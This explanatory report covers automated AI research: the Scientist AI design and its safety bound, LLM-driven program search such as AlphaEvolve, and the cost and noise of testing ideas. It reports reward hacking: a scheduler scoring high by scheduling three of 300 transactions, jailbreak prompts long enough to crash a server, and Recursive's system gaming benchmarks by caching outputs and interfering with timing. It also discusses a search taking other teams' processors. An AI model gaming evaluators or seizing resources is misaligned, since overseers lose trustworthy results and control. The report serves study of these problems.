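In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that averages over two theories when both fit the data equally well. It has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", so the question of which experiment would decide between the theories has to come from a person or from software that a person wrote.

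Someone also has to choose the hypotheses before expected information gain can rank experiments. An engineer who wants to use the new rule on a large model may not care why it works. For her, the larger-model experiment is better because it directly tests whether the speed-up survives.

There are too many possible experiments to score each one, so the 2025 design includes a generator that is more likely to propose experiments with a higher expected gain. To train it efficiently, developers would have the system repeatedly generate a hypothetical experiment, pick a plausible theory and simulate the outcome. A second network would learn from these simulations to estimate the gain.

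Such a generator does favour some experiments over others, and Bengio and colleagues warn that it might find ways to tamper with the sources of information. An informative experiment can also be unacceptable without any tampering. For example, taking over another team's processors would allow a larger and more revealing test, and the formula does not penalise theft. Bengio and colleagues propose excluding such actions from the experiments under consideration and having another copy of the system estimate the probability of harm. Choosing an informative experiment thus requires a criterion and some limits, but the system does not need to care what happens after the question is answered.

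The calculation also accounts only for the next step. Building a better measuring tool may reveal nothing by itself but make the next ten experiments possible. A bounded service could handle this by scoring the whole eleven-step plan as one answer. But longer plans give the search more opportunities to find the strategies that worry Yudkowsky.

### Keeping consequences out of training

A system designed only to predict might still acquire hidden goals in training. To address this, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes first converting ordinary text into records of who said what. For example, the false statement "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." Training on these records should teach the predictor to explain what people say, including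 their lies and ambitions, without imitating it.

They also require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The predictor can still forecast the effects of an action, including the effects of publishing its own forecast. But developers must not keep a version because its forecasts led to better outcomes.

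The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind a safety filter, raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. The argument is that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that C should be modest because nothing in training favours those errors. In one illustration, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the filter wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of them. If each error occurred independently in one predictor in a hundred, only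 one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 errors.

The theorem follows in a few lines from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it. The number in the illustration also depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem does not assume. Errors in neural networks often have a common cause, and a single blind spot about gradual manipulation might cause all 10,000.

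Bengio and colleagues also consider the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments, use tools and adapt. They propose putting any necessary agency in the harness, which would also check proposed actions before carrying them out. People can read and audit that code, whereas a goal in a network's parameters is much harder to find. The theorem does not cover the safety of such larger systems. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, says it is now working on agentic extensions.

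An automated laboratory built this way might query Scientist AI for the most informative experiment, run it, add the result to the data and repeat. The 2025 paper lists repeated querying and execution as one way a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The design therefore supports the claim that an intelligent component need not be agentic more than it supports the claim that a complete research system can avoid agency.

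The ban on feedback from consequences could hinder AI research in particular. A company would naturally train or select the successor to a research system based on whether the system's suggestions led to better models, but the design prohibits this. The results can enter the data for a later training run as ordinary observations, so the next predictor can learn which suggestions worked, but nobody may select it for making successful ones. It is unknown whether this handicap is small. The design also depends on converting text into attributed claims, and that conversion has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

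### One question or many

Much of the disagreement comes from using "goal" to mean both a search for the answer to one question and an aim that lasts across many questions. A chess program asked for the best move may examine millions of positions, but its search ends when it outputs a move. A research system with a lasting aim could have a reason to give a worse answer now to gain something later. For example, it might recommend a less informative experiment because the result would persuade managers to give it more computing power.

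The 2025 paper makes a similar distinction for prediction. A system that maximised its long-run accuracy would have an incentive to make the world more predictable, but one that gives the most accurate answer to the present question has no such incentive, although it may search just as hard.

Gwern's argument about learning mostly concerns choices within a single question, such as which label to request or how long to compute, and a bounded service can make those choices. This point affects the economic argument less, because that argument depends on what people want and how much they slow the work down. If a company gains by removing the person who chooses each question, something else will have to choose the questions, and a system that keeps track of the whole project is an obvious candidate.

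The argument from planning does not establish that research requires a lasting goal. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to claim that training for research skill produces an inclination to use it beyond the assigned question. Their warning about dangerous plans still applies to a system that answers once and stops, because a time limit does not restrict what the answer can contain. A system asked how a company can build the most capable AI within a year has a lot of room to propose a harmful plan, even if it runs for only an hour, while one asked which of twenty code changes saves the most time has almost none.

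## How does program search with language models work, and what has it improved in AI?

A search loop can combine thousands of small, tested edits from a language model into a program that the model could not have written in one attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, has shortened the training time of Google's language models, which is an example of AI improving AI without a persistent agent.

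### The loop step by step

Program search with language models is a form of evolutionary search, in which software keeps a population of candidate programs, makes altered copies of the better ones and drops many of the rest. Programmers have evolved code this way for decades, but they had to design the rules for altering it themselves, which was hard. A language model trained on a lot of code can make the changes instead, because many of its edits run and some contain a good idea.

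To start, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that returns one or more numbers. The harness then repeats this cycle:

```
put the starting program in every island
repeat until the budget runs out:
    island   = choose one population at random
    parent   = choose a program there, favouring high scores
    examples = choose other good programs from the same island
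    prompt   = instructions + examples + parent + their scores
    edit     = language_model(prompt)      # one call, no memory
    child    = apply edit to parent
    run the quick test, then the longer test, then the full test,
        dropping child as soon as it does badly
    if child passed: store it in island with its scores
    now and then: restart the weakest islands from the strongest
return the program with the best score
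```

The rule for choosing parents has to favour good programs without always taking the best one. FunSearch, the forerunner of AlphaEvolve that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, groups programs that score identically on every test. It chooses group i with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T),

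where s is a group's score and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose an island holds two programs, which train a small language model to a target loss in 176 and 180 seconds, and the score is minus the time. At T = 4 the harness picks the faster one 73% of the time, and at T = 1 it picks it 98% of the time. FunSearch lowers the temperature as an island fills up and then raises it again, so it alternates between exploring and concentrating on its best programs. Within a group it prefers shorter programs.

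FunSearch's prompt contains two programs in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, and the model has to write version 2. AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include test results and research papers, as well as instructions that a model writes and the search evolves alongside the programs. Its model usually returns passages from the parent program paired with their replacements, and the harness makes the substitutions.

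Staged evaluation saves computing time because a program that crashes on a small test never reaches the full one. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe stages of increasing difficulty, where a candidate advances only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones. They also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, but code produces the main scores.

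### Why the populations stay separate

With a single population, one early success can take over. Its descendants score best, so the harness keeps choosing them as parents, and soon every prompt shows variations on the same idea. The search may then reach a local optimum, where every small change makes the program worse even though a very different program would be better. A different approach often starts out worse and needs many edits before it outperforms the current best.

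Islands give a new approach time to improve, because each prompt draws on only one island and the approach doesn't have to compete with the best programs on the others. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare this to running several small experiments at once, stopping the ones that are stuck and giving the promising ones more time.

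OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, mixes its populations more gently, by moving some programs between islands at intervals. *CreativeBench* (2026), a test of machine creativity, ran OpenEvolve with five islands and an exchange every 50 generations. AlphaEvolve's database also borrows from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best of each kind, so that a short program can survive alongside a faster but longer one.

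### One line of descent

The table shows one program and its descendants in a search for faster training. The times are invented, and a real run would make many other calls between these rows. Islands A and B both start with a program that takes 180 seconds.

| Step | What the prompt shows | Proposed edit | Test result | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The starting program | Process more text per step as training goes on | 176 s | Stores it in A |
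| 2 | The 176 s program and a 179 s one that takes larger steps | Combine the two ideas | Loss shoots up in the quick test | Drops it without a full run |
| 3 | The same two programs | Combine them, but start with small steps | 171 s | Stores it in A |
| 4 | No model call | None | Best times: A 171 s, B 177 s | Empties B and copies the 171 s program into it |
| 5 | The 171 s program, now in B | Let each token draw only on nearby text | 173 s | Stores it in B |
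| 6 | The 173 s and 171 s programs | Widen that range during training | 165 s | Stores it in B |

At step 5 the new program is slower than its parent, but it contains the idea behind the later 165-second result. The harness's storage rule allowed it to keep the slower program, without any prediction that the program would lead to that result. A rule that kept only the best program would have discarded the idea.

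The model that proposed the edit at step 3 had no record of the failure at step 2 and could easily have repeated it. Such repetition is common. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines models added in these searches were identical to lines the same run had already deleted, and that the share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. On mathematical tasks, an ordinary tuning program that adjusted the numbers in a half-finished candidate often matched or beat the search's final result. The model contributed to those tasks mostly through early changes of structure, and a tuning program could have done much of the later work.

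### From single functions to whole files

FunSearch was first used in pure mathematics. The goal of the cap set problem is to find the largest set of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

It did so by evolving a short function that gave every point a priority. A fixed program, called the skeleton, then added points in order of priority and skipped any that would complete a line. *FunSearch* (Fawzi, 2026) stresses that the choice of skeleton was crucial, partly because this one guaranteed a valid set whatever the model wrote. Even so, only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points, and the experiments used on the order of a million samples from the model.

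People also improved the search between runs. While working on a related problem about how fast cap sets grow with dimension, Romera-Paredes and colleagues read one of the evolved functions and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, so they restricted the next search to symmetric solutions. The original search had raised a lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted one eventually raised it to 2.2202. FunSearch could not make that change itself, because it can only search the space a person has defined.

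AlphaEvolve extended the method from one Python function of at most 20 lines to whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language. FunSearch needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one ordinary processor, while AlphaEvolve can spend hours testing a candidate on specialised chips. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples because it uses much stronger models. In 2025 it used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer but better ones. When Novikov and colleagues used only a small model, the results got worse. Program search can therefore benefit from better models without becoming more agentic.

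In its most famous result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The program that found this method was the product of 15 successive edits, which changed how the program started, how it measured error and how much randomness it used.

### What AlphaEvolve improved at Google

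Novikov and colleagues report four improvements to Google's computing systems. A kernel is a small program that performs one heavily used operation on a chip, and a TPU is Google's AI chip.

| Target | What the search changed | How it tested candidates | Gain | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | A function that ranks machines for a waiting job | A simulator using records of past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of computing resources on average | All of Google's data centres, including non-AI work |
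| Training kernel | The rule for dividing a large matrix multiplication into blocks | Running time on real TPUs | Kernel 23% faster on average | 1% off Gemini's total training time |
| Attention code | Low-level code that a compiler had generated | Running time, plus a comparison with the original's output | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding steps 15% faster | One setup of one heavily used model, running on graphics processors |
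| TPU circuit | The written design of an arithmetic circuit | Chip area, power use and checks of correctness | Removed unnecessary bits | One circuit; later design software found the same saving independently |

The kernel result shows how a large gain on one component can be a small gain for the whole system. The kernel became 23% faster but training time fell by only 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. At 1% a round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. Novikov and colleagues say that each round of the feedback loop, from a better Gemini to a better AlphaEvolve, takes months.

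AlphaEvolve also tuned the kernel in days, which had taken engineers several months. For the scheduler, Google preferred AlphaEvolve's result to a neural network trained for the same job, partly because the result is a formula of a few lines that engineers could read.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days the system found better rules for deciding what data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Google released the system to all its cloud customers in July. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training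 speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality, in a three-week search that tried nearly 6,000 programs. Schrödinger, which makes software for simulating molecules, used it to speed up both the training and the use of its neural networks about fourfold.

These gains are much larger than Google's 1%, probably in part because engineers had already spent more effort on Gemini's training code. The customer stories are also selected successes, so we can't tell from them how often a search finds nothing useful. Still, they show that the method works on several organisations' training code, with evaluators that Google did not write.

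### Simpler searches at equal cost

Novikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve needs islands and an archive of past programs by giving the model the same starting program every time. The results were worse on both of the mathematical problems they tried. But every old program in a prompt uses tokens that could have gone toward another attempt.

In November 2026, Xu, Han and colleagues measured that cost in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* They used 40 problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contests in which entrants look for good solutions to problems with no known exact answer, such as planning a patrol route. Each search used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran three times on each problem. Each run could spend 600,000 tokens, or about four dollars, counting every model call. The searches received results on five public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score.

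| Search | How it spends its tokens | Programs tested per problem | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Writes separate programs and never revises them | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Evolves programs from an archive | 27 | 1402 |
| AIDE | Grows a tree of drafts and improves the best one | 47 | 1429 |
| Sequential refinement | Revises one program throughout | 36 | 1458 |
| FlashEvolve | Makes short series of revisions, mostly starting from the best program so far | 41 | 1542 |
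| Independent refinement | Makes short series of revisions, each starting from scratch | 54 | 1560 |

Revising programs in response to test results clearly helped. Independent refinement beat best-of-N by 133 points and ShinkaEvolve by 158. In a separate round with 50 public cases, OpenEvolve finished about 200 points behind both independent refinement and FlashEvolve, which Xu and colleagues designed. FlashEvolve's extra rules for reusing the best program and restarting after failures brought no clear gain.

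ShinkaEvolve tested so few candidates because archived programs filled almost half of each prompt. It also improved less per candidate. With twice the budget, it tested more programs than FlashEvolve had but still scored 108 points lower.

The most important limit of this result is the small budget. A search that tests 27 programs has barely begun to build an archive. ShinkaEvolve was still improving when its tokens ran out, and Klarna's search tested more than 200 times as many candidates. Three runs per search can also reliably detect only differences of about 61 points or more. FlashEvolve's lead over best-of-N was clear on ALE-Bench but not on two other sets of problems, and with five public cases the lead came mainly from the ten problems that Xu and colleagues had used while developing FlashEvolve. They also ran their own adaptations of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve.

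In longer runs, evolution had a large advantage on one task and little or none on most others. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analysed 600 runs of 200 rounds each, covering three evolutionary methods and five tasks. Each program proposed by evolution used about six times as many tokens as one written from scratch. When both approaches used the same number of tokens, evolution beat repeatedly writing programs from scratch by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. On a scheduler for serving language models, the task closest to AI development, the two approaches performed equally well.

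Evolution's lead was 23–28% in the other three combinations, all of which involved the Heilbronn problem. The task is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible, and a good arrangement can keep improving through many small edits. These margins may understate evolution's advantage, because its scores were still rising when the comparison ended. The best method also depends on the budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that, on one task, a method that looked worst in a single run was best with forty.

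*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared two simple methods, random sampling and a sequential version of it, with specialised evolutionary systems in four fields, including machine-learning competitions. In every field, at least one simple method matched or beat the specialised system. On mathematical problems, changing the space of programs being searched improved the results of both simple and complex methods. This is consistent with the symmetry example from FunSearch, where people made the biggest improvement by redefining the search.

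All of these comparisons are between fixed procedures, so they don't show whether an agent would do better than a search loop. They suggest that bounded systems don't need to be as complex as AlphaEvolve. On many tasks, a developer could get most of the benefit by having a model revise a program a few times and then start again.

### What people supply

In the basic loop, the model only proposes edits and is not told whether the harness keeps them. Fixed rules determine everything else. Only the database carries over from one step to the next, and it holds programs and scores but no plan, however long the search runs. A developer can make the loop more agentic by replacing the single model call with a coding agent that tests its own ideas before submitting one.

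People decide what to improve, supply the starting code and write the evaluator, which is usually the hardest part. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) warns other mathematicians that AlphaEvolve "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness". In one run that Oved and colleagues examined, a program for scheduling 300 database transactions scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them.

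A Google DeepMind project illustrates the human work involved. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted better probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a simple probe and a score that combined false alarms with missed attacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible one. Some of its designs used the same central idea as a probe the researchers had invented themselves.

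The researchers prepared in several rounds. They would build an evaluator, run a small search, check the winners on measures the search had not used, find out why the winners did less well on those measures, and then run a larger search. Some apparent progress was only luck in a noisy test. In a related project, AlphaEvolve wrote prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, and the evaluator counted a missing reply as a success. The search produced extremely long prompts that crashed the server and so counted as successes. The researchers had to notice this reward hacking and change the score. They found such surprises common.

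An agent can also take over some of this work, using the search loop as one of its tools. Google Cloud's product documentation, *Use AlphaEvolve*, describes add-ons that let a coding assistant set up a search, monitor it and put the best result back into the user's code. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of agents that improve algorithms for quantum computers.

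### Which AI research fits the format

According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, a suitable problem has a fast evaluator, a score that reflects partial progress and an isolated piece of code to evolve. Fawzi adds that it helps if a short program can express the solution. AlphaEvolve relaxed the requirements on speed and size, but it still needs automatic scoring and has to compare many candidates.

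Much of the engineering behind AI meets these conditions. Software can measure how fast kernels, schedulers and compilers run, and each has an existing version to compare with. The conditions also hold for the rules that adjust a small model's parameters during training and for the design of small networks such as probes.

Program search can also be applied to training data. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a search over programs that generate text for a model's early training. In each round, a language model receives the current program, its score, the learning curves of the last two candidates and a small sample of the data that the trained model will later have to handle. It then rewrites the whole program. The harness keeps the new version if it does at least as well as the best so far, and otherwise goes back to the last one it accepted. This is about as simple as a search loop can be, but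 it automates the choice of what text to use for early training, which researchers would otherwise make by judgement.

Program search works less well when each test is expensive or the result is hard to score. Testing one new design for the largest language models could require training a model from scratch, which rules out trying thousands of designs. A project to find out why a model gives dishonest answers might end in an explanation, and no simple program can score how good an explanation is. A person could turn part of that project into a search, for example by asking for a probe that detects dishonest answers as accurately as possible. But someone would first have to decide that such a probe was worth having and collect examples of dishonesty to test it on.

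## How far do the cost and noise of testing ideas limit automated search?

FunSearch's cap set of 512 points was hard to find but is easy to check. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program only has to confirm that, for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, the third point is not in the set. A laptop can do this in about a second, and the answer is the same every time.

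A new training method has no such check. Someone has to train one model with the method and another without it, then compare them. Their results would differ a little even if the method did nothing, because each run starts from random parameters and uses the training text in a random order. The result can also depend on which text is used and how carefully each method's settings were tuned. Language models can propose training methods much faster than anyone can test them, so the speed of automated search depends heavily on how much each test costs and how reliable it is.

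### How many runs a comparison needs

The random choices in a training run come from a starting number called the seed. Let σ be the noise, meaning the standard deviation of the final score across runs that differ only in their seed, and let δ be the true gain from a new method. If a researcher runs the old and new methods n times each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

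σ√(2/n).

By a common convention, a useless method should appear to make a difference only 5% of the time. The observed difference therefore has to exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. A method that works should pass 80% of the time (its "power"), which requires the true gain to lie another 0.84 standard deviations above that bar. So δ has to equal 2.80 × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)² runs per method.

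Because the formula squares the gain, halving the gain quadruples the computing time needed. The table applies the formula to two kinds of run on a single processor. A run takes five minutes in autoresearch, Karpathy's system for improving a small language model. In *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026), runs of the largest models took 23 hours on an old, slow processor. Even those models had only 15 million active parameters, the ones used for any given token.

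| True gain | Runs per method | Total time, 5-minute runs | Total time, 23-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the noise | 4 | 40 minutes | 8 days |
| Equal to the noise | 16 | 2.7 hours | 31 days |
| Half the noise | 63 | 10.5 hours | 4 months |
| A tenth of the noise | 1,570 | 11 days | 8 years |

Researchers can reduce the noise by pairing runs, so that the old and new methods start from the same seed and share some of the same random variation. Xin measured scores in bits per byte, a version of the cross-entropy loss that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. For the smallest model, the seed noise was about 0.0010. The difference between two unrelated runs should then vary by about 0.0014, but between paired runs it varied by only 0.0007. With pairing, detecting a gain of 0.0005 would take 32 runs (16 pairs) instead of 126. Both noise figures come from a handful of runs,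 so the reduction in runs is approximate.

### The luck of the best candidate

The formula covers one comparison planned in advance. A search loop makes hundreds of comparisons and keeps the idea with the best score, which is usually inflated by luck. Suppose a loop tests 1,000 useless ideas once each. The chance that every score stays below t standard deviations above average is Φ(t)¹⁰⁰⁰, where Φ(t) is the chance that a single score does. This is one half when t ≈ 3.2, so the best useless idea typically looks 3.2 standard deviations better than average. That result would be very convincing if only one idea had been tested. If one of the thousand ideas does work, with a true gain equal to one standard deviation of the noise, it will come first only about one time in sixty.

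Giving every idea 63 runs would solve much of the problem but take a great deal of compute. Testing in stages takes less because most ideas get few runs and only those that do well get many more. The table compares three procedures for testing 1,000 ideas, only one of which works, using five-minute runs. In the staged version, each idea gets one run, the best 100 get nine more, and the best ten of those get another 63. Each stage ignores the scores from earlier ones. The last two procedures also run the old method 63 times and apply the 5% test at the end.

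| Procedure | Time on one processor | Chance of finding a gain twice the noise | Chance of finding a gain half the noise | Useless ideas accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, keep the best | 3.5 days | 12% | 0.4% | Nearly 1 |
| Staged budget | 9 days | 76% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 63 runs each | 219 days | Almost 100% | 80% | 25 |

The staged search loses most small gains at the first screen, where an idea whose gain is half the size of the noise has only a 22% chance of reaching the top 100. But it still finds about three times as many small gains per run as full testing does. If a language model can supply new ideas cheaply, losing some good ones matters less. Full testing also accepts more useless ideas, because about 2.5% of useless ideas pass as improvements by chance.

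The final runs have to be new ones because an idea's earlier scores include the luck that got it selected. If the best of 1,000 useless ideas is tested again with new seeds, its expected gain is zero.

Staged testing is already common in automated research. *Self-Improving Hyperagents* describes a system that tries each new agent on ten tasks before giving it the full set. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud processors, gave autoresearch 16 processors, using cheaper ones to screen ideas and faster ones to validate the winners. Autoresearch reached its best result in about 8 hours, compared with a simulated 72 hours on one processor. This was about nine times faster, but it used about 128 processor-hours instead of 72. Running tests in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of tests needed.

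### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Repeated runs average out seed noise, but they can't correct an unfair comparison. Xin tested a change to Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that came out of the NanoGPT Speedrun. The change varies the strength of weight decay during training. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. With the same settings for both versions, the new one was ahead by 0.035 bits per byte, or 35 times the seed noise. By the formula above, a single run of each would have been enough to show the difference.

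About 90% of that difference came from tuning. The shared settings happened to suit the new version better, and when Xin tuned each version separately, the difference shrank to 0.0026. What remained was probably real, since the new version did better with all four paired seeds.

An automated search can easily make this mistake by changing a method and then trying 20 settings for the new version without trying any more for the old one. A fair test gives both versions the same amount of tuning, which again multiplies the compute needed. Xin needed 81 completed runs to assess this one change at three small sizes.

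### Does a small gain survive in a large model?

Nobody can afford dozens of full-size training runs for every idea, so developers rely on proxy experiments, which use small, cheap models to predict results in large ones. The prediction can be wrong even when the result in the small model is certain.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of this problem for training methods. An optimizer is a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and AdamW has long been the standard one. Other researchers had claimed that their optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared ten of them with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, repeating the process until no change helped. Then they worked out how many tokens AdamW would need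 to reach the same loss as each rival, so a speedup of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 1.4 times as many tokens.

After this tuning, the best optimizers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The fitted trend predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Many earlier studies had used a weak baseline, and adjusting a single setting in one popular recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast. Stopping runs early to save money was also risky, because the loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times before training ended.

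Gains do not always shrink as models get larger. The part of Xin's gain that survived tuning grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte as the models became eight times larger, although the two larger sizes had only one seed per setting. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the optimizer study, tested Hyperball, a method that fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix and lets training change only its direction. Hyperball raised Muon's speedup over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters from about 10% to 20–30%. An 8-billion-parameter model also did better than its AdamW baseline, though the researchers chose the settings at that size by hand.

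On a public version of the speedrun that counts training steps, Muon reached the target in 3,325 steps both with and without Hyperball, and the final loss differed by only 0.0008. A search loop that kept only clear improvements on this small proxy might have dropped Hyperball. Proxy experiments can therefore lead a search to reject methods that would help large models, as well as to accept methods that won't.

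The result also depends on what the test measures. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW from matched starting points, and Muon won all 20 comparisons when both used the same amount of data. AdamW was ahead on language when the two were compared by training time, because Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time. A more efficient implementation could change that result. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also found that Muon learned more per step in models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

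Fine-tuning, which trains a model further for a particular use, can also reverse the ranking. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuned models whose original training used one optimizer or the other. The AdamW models did better once the original training had used enough data, and larger models reached this point at a lower ratio of data to parameters. A search that scores candidates by their loss at the end of the original training would not detect this reversal.

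Muon has still worked in very large models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that it reached a lower loss than AdamW when training a 72-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of text, while processing twice as much text per step. So the small speedruns produced something useful, but learning when it helps required experiments at many sizes.

### Choosing problems that are cheap to test

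Autoresearch avoids much of the computation needed to test ideas by using a small problem. A coding agent edits one training file, trains a small language model for five minutes on a single processor, and keeps the change if the score on held-out text improves. It can run about 12 experiments an hour.

In Karpathy's run, the agent made 20 improvements to a 12-layer model, which were later applied to a 24-layer model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the larger model's time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is better evidence than the 700 scores from the smaller model, because the agent had not used the larger model to choose its changes. However, it supports only the 20 changes together, and some of them may have done nothing.

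A loop that always compares new candidates with the current best also has a problem with luck. Once a lucky score sets the record, a real improvement may fail to beat it, so noise can block good changes as well as let useless ones in. *GEAR*, by Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026), gives autoresearch a population of programs instead of a single best one. The researchers ran four versions for 100 experiments each:

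| Version | What chooses the program to build on | Best score in bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoresearch | The agent keeps only the best program | 0.98232 |
| GEAR-Prompt | The agent follows written instructions for managing a population | 0.98001 |
| GEAR-Fixed | A fixed program manages the population | 0.97914 |
| GEAR-Evolve | A program manages the population, and the agent may edit it | 0.97658 |

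The original version made 97% of its progress in the first 25 experiments and none after the fiftieth. GEAR-Evolve tried a deeper model in its second experiment and got a worse result, but kept the program. About 35 experiments later, after it had cut the amount of text processed per step, it tried the extra depth again and succeeded.

Jeddi and colleagues ran each version only once. Seed noise probably doesn't explain all of GEAR-Evolve's lead, but a second search with the same version might have reached a different result. GEAR also counts a gain of 0.00015 as a real improvement without measuring how much scores vary between seeds. It runs each program once, but if the noise is as large as that gain, confirming the gain would take 16 runs of each program.

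The company Recursive chose its three benchmarks for similar reasons. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) says that they have clear metrics, relatively low variance and evaluators that developers can protect against cheating. Recursive's system proposes ideas, runs the experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next. It pursues many lines of research at once.

| Benchmark | Previous best | Recursive's result |
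|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch's five-minute task | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed of 235 kernels, where 1 is the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first result is large. The new program reaches the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the previous best program, which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had produced. Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from the previous program and ran it with ten seeds before making the comparison. The speedrun gain is under 3%, on a problem people had already worked on for two years.

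In a talk about the results, also called *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Recursive's co-founder Richard Socher (2026) said that the search for the five-minute task took a day or two. Besides tuning settings, the system found a way to look up short sequences of tokens in tables and feed the entries into several parts of the network. Socher also said that improving a small outside model is not yet true recursive self-improvement, in which a system would update every part of itself.

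These successes are mainly evidence about research that has a fast and reliable test. Prime Intellect, a company that ran 153 automated attempts at a version of the speedrun with 18 models, writes in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that it has no strong conviction that methods found this way would scale. Each attempt ran for up to eight days on eight processors, or about 1,500 processor-hours. Even when a single test takes five minutes, a fair comparison of two research systems needs many whole searches.

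### When the search exploits the test

Noise makes some useless ideas look good. A search can also find ideas that raise the score because of a flaw in the evaluator. A secondary account, BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, says Recursive's system tried to game all three benchmarks, for example by storing earlier outputs and interfering with the timing. Recursive responded with increasingly strict checks.

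The company Weco studied this problem with AIDE², a system that improves research agents by rewriting their code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model, on a fixed dollar budget, and sees a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, another agent proposes a change to the research agent's code. The system then grades the new version on private data that the research agent can't see, and keeps it only if its grade beats the current best.

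In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

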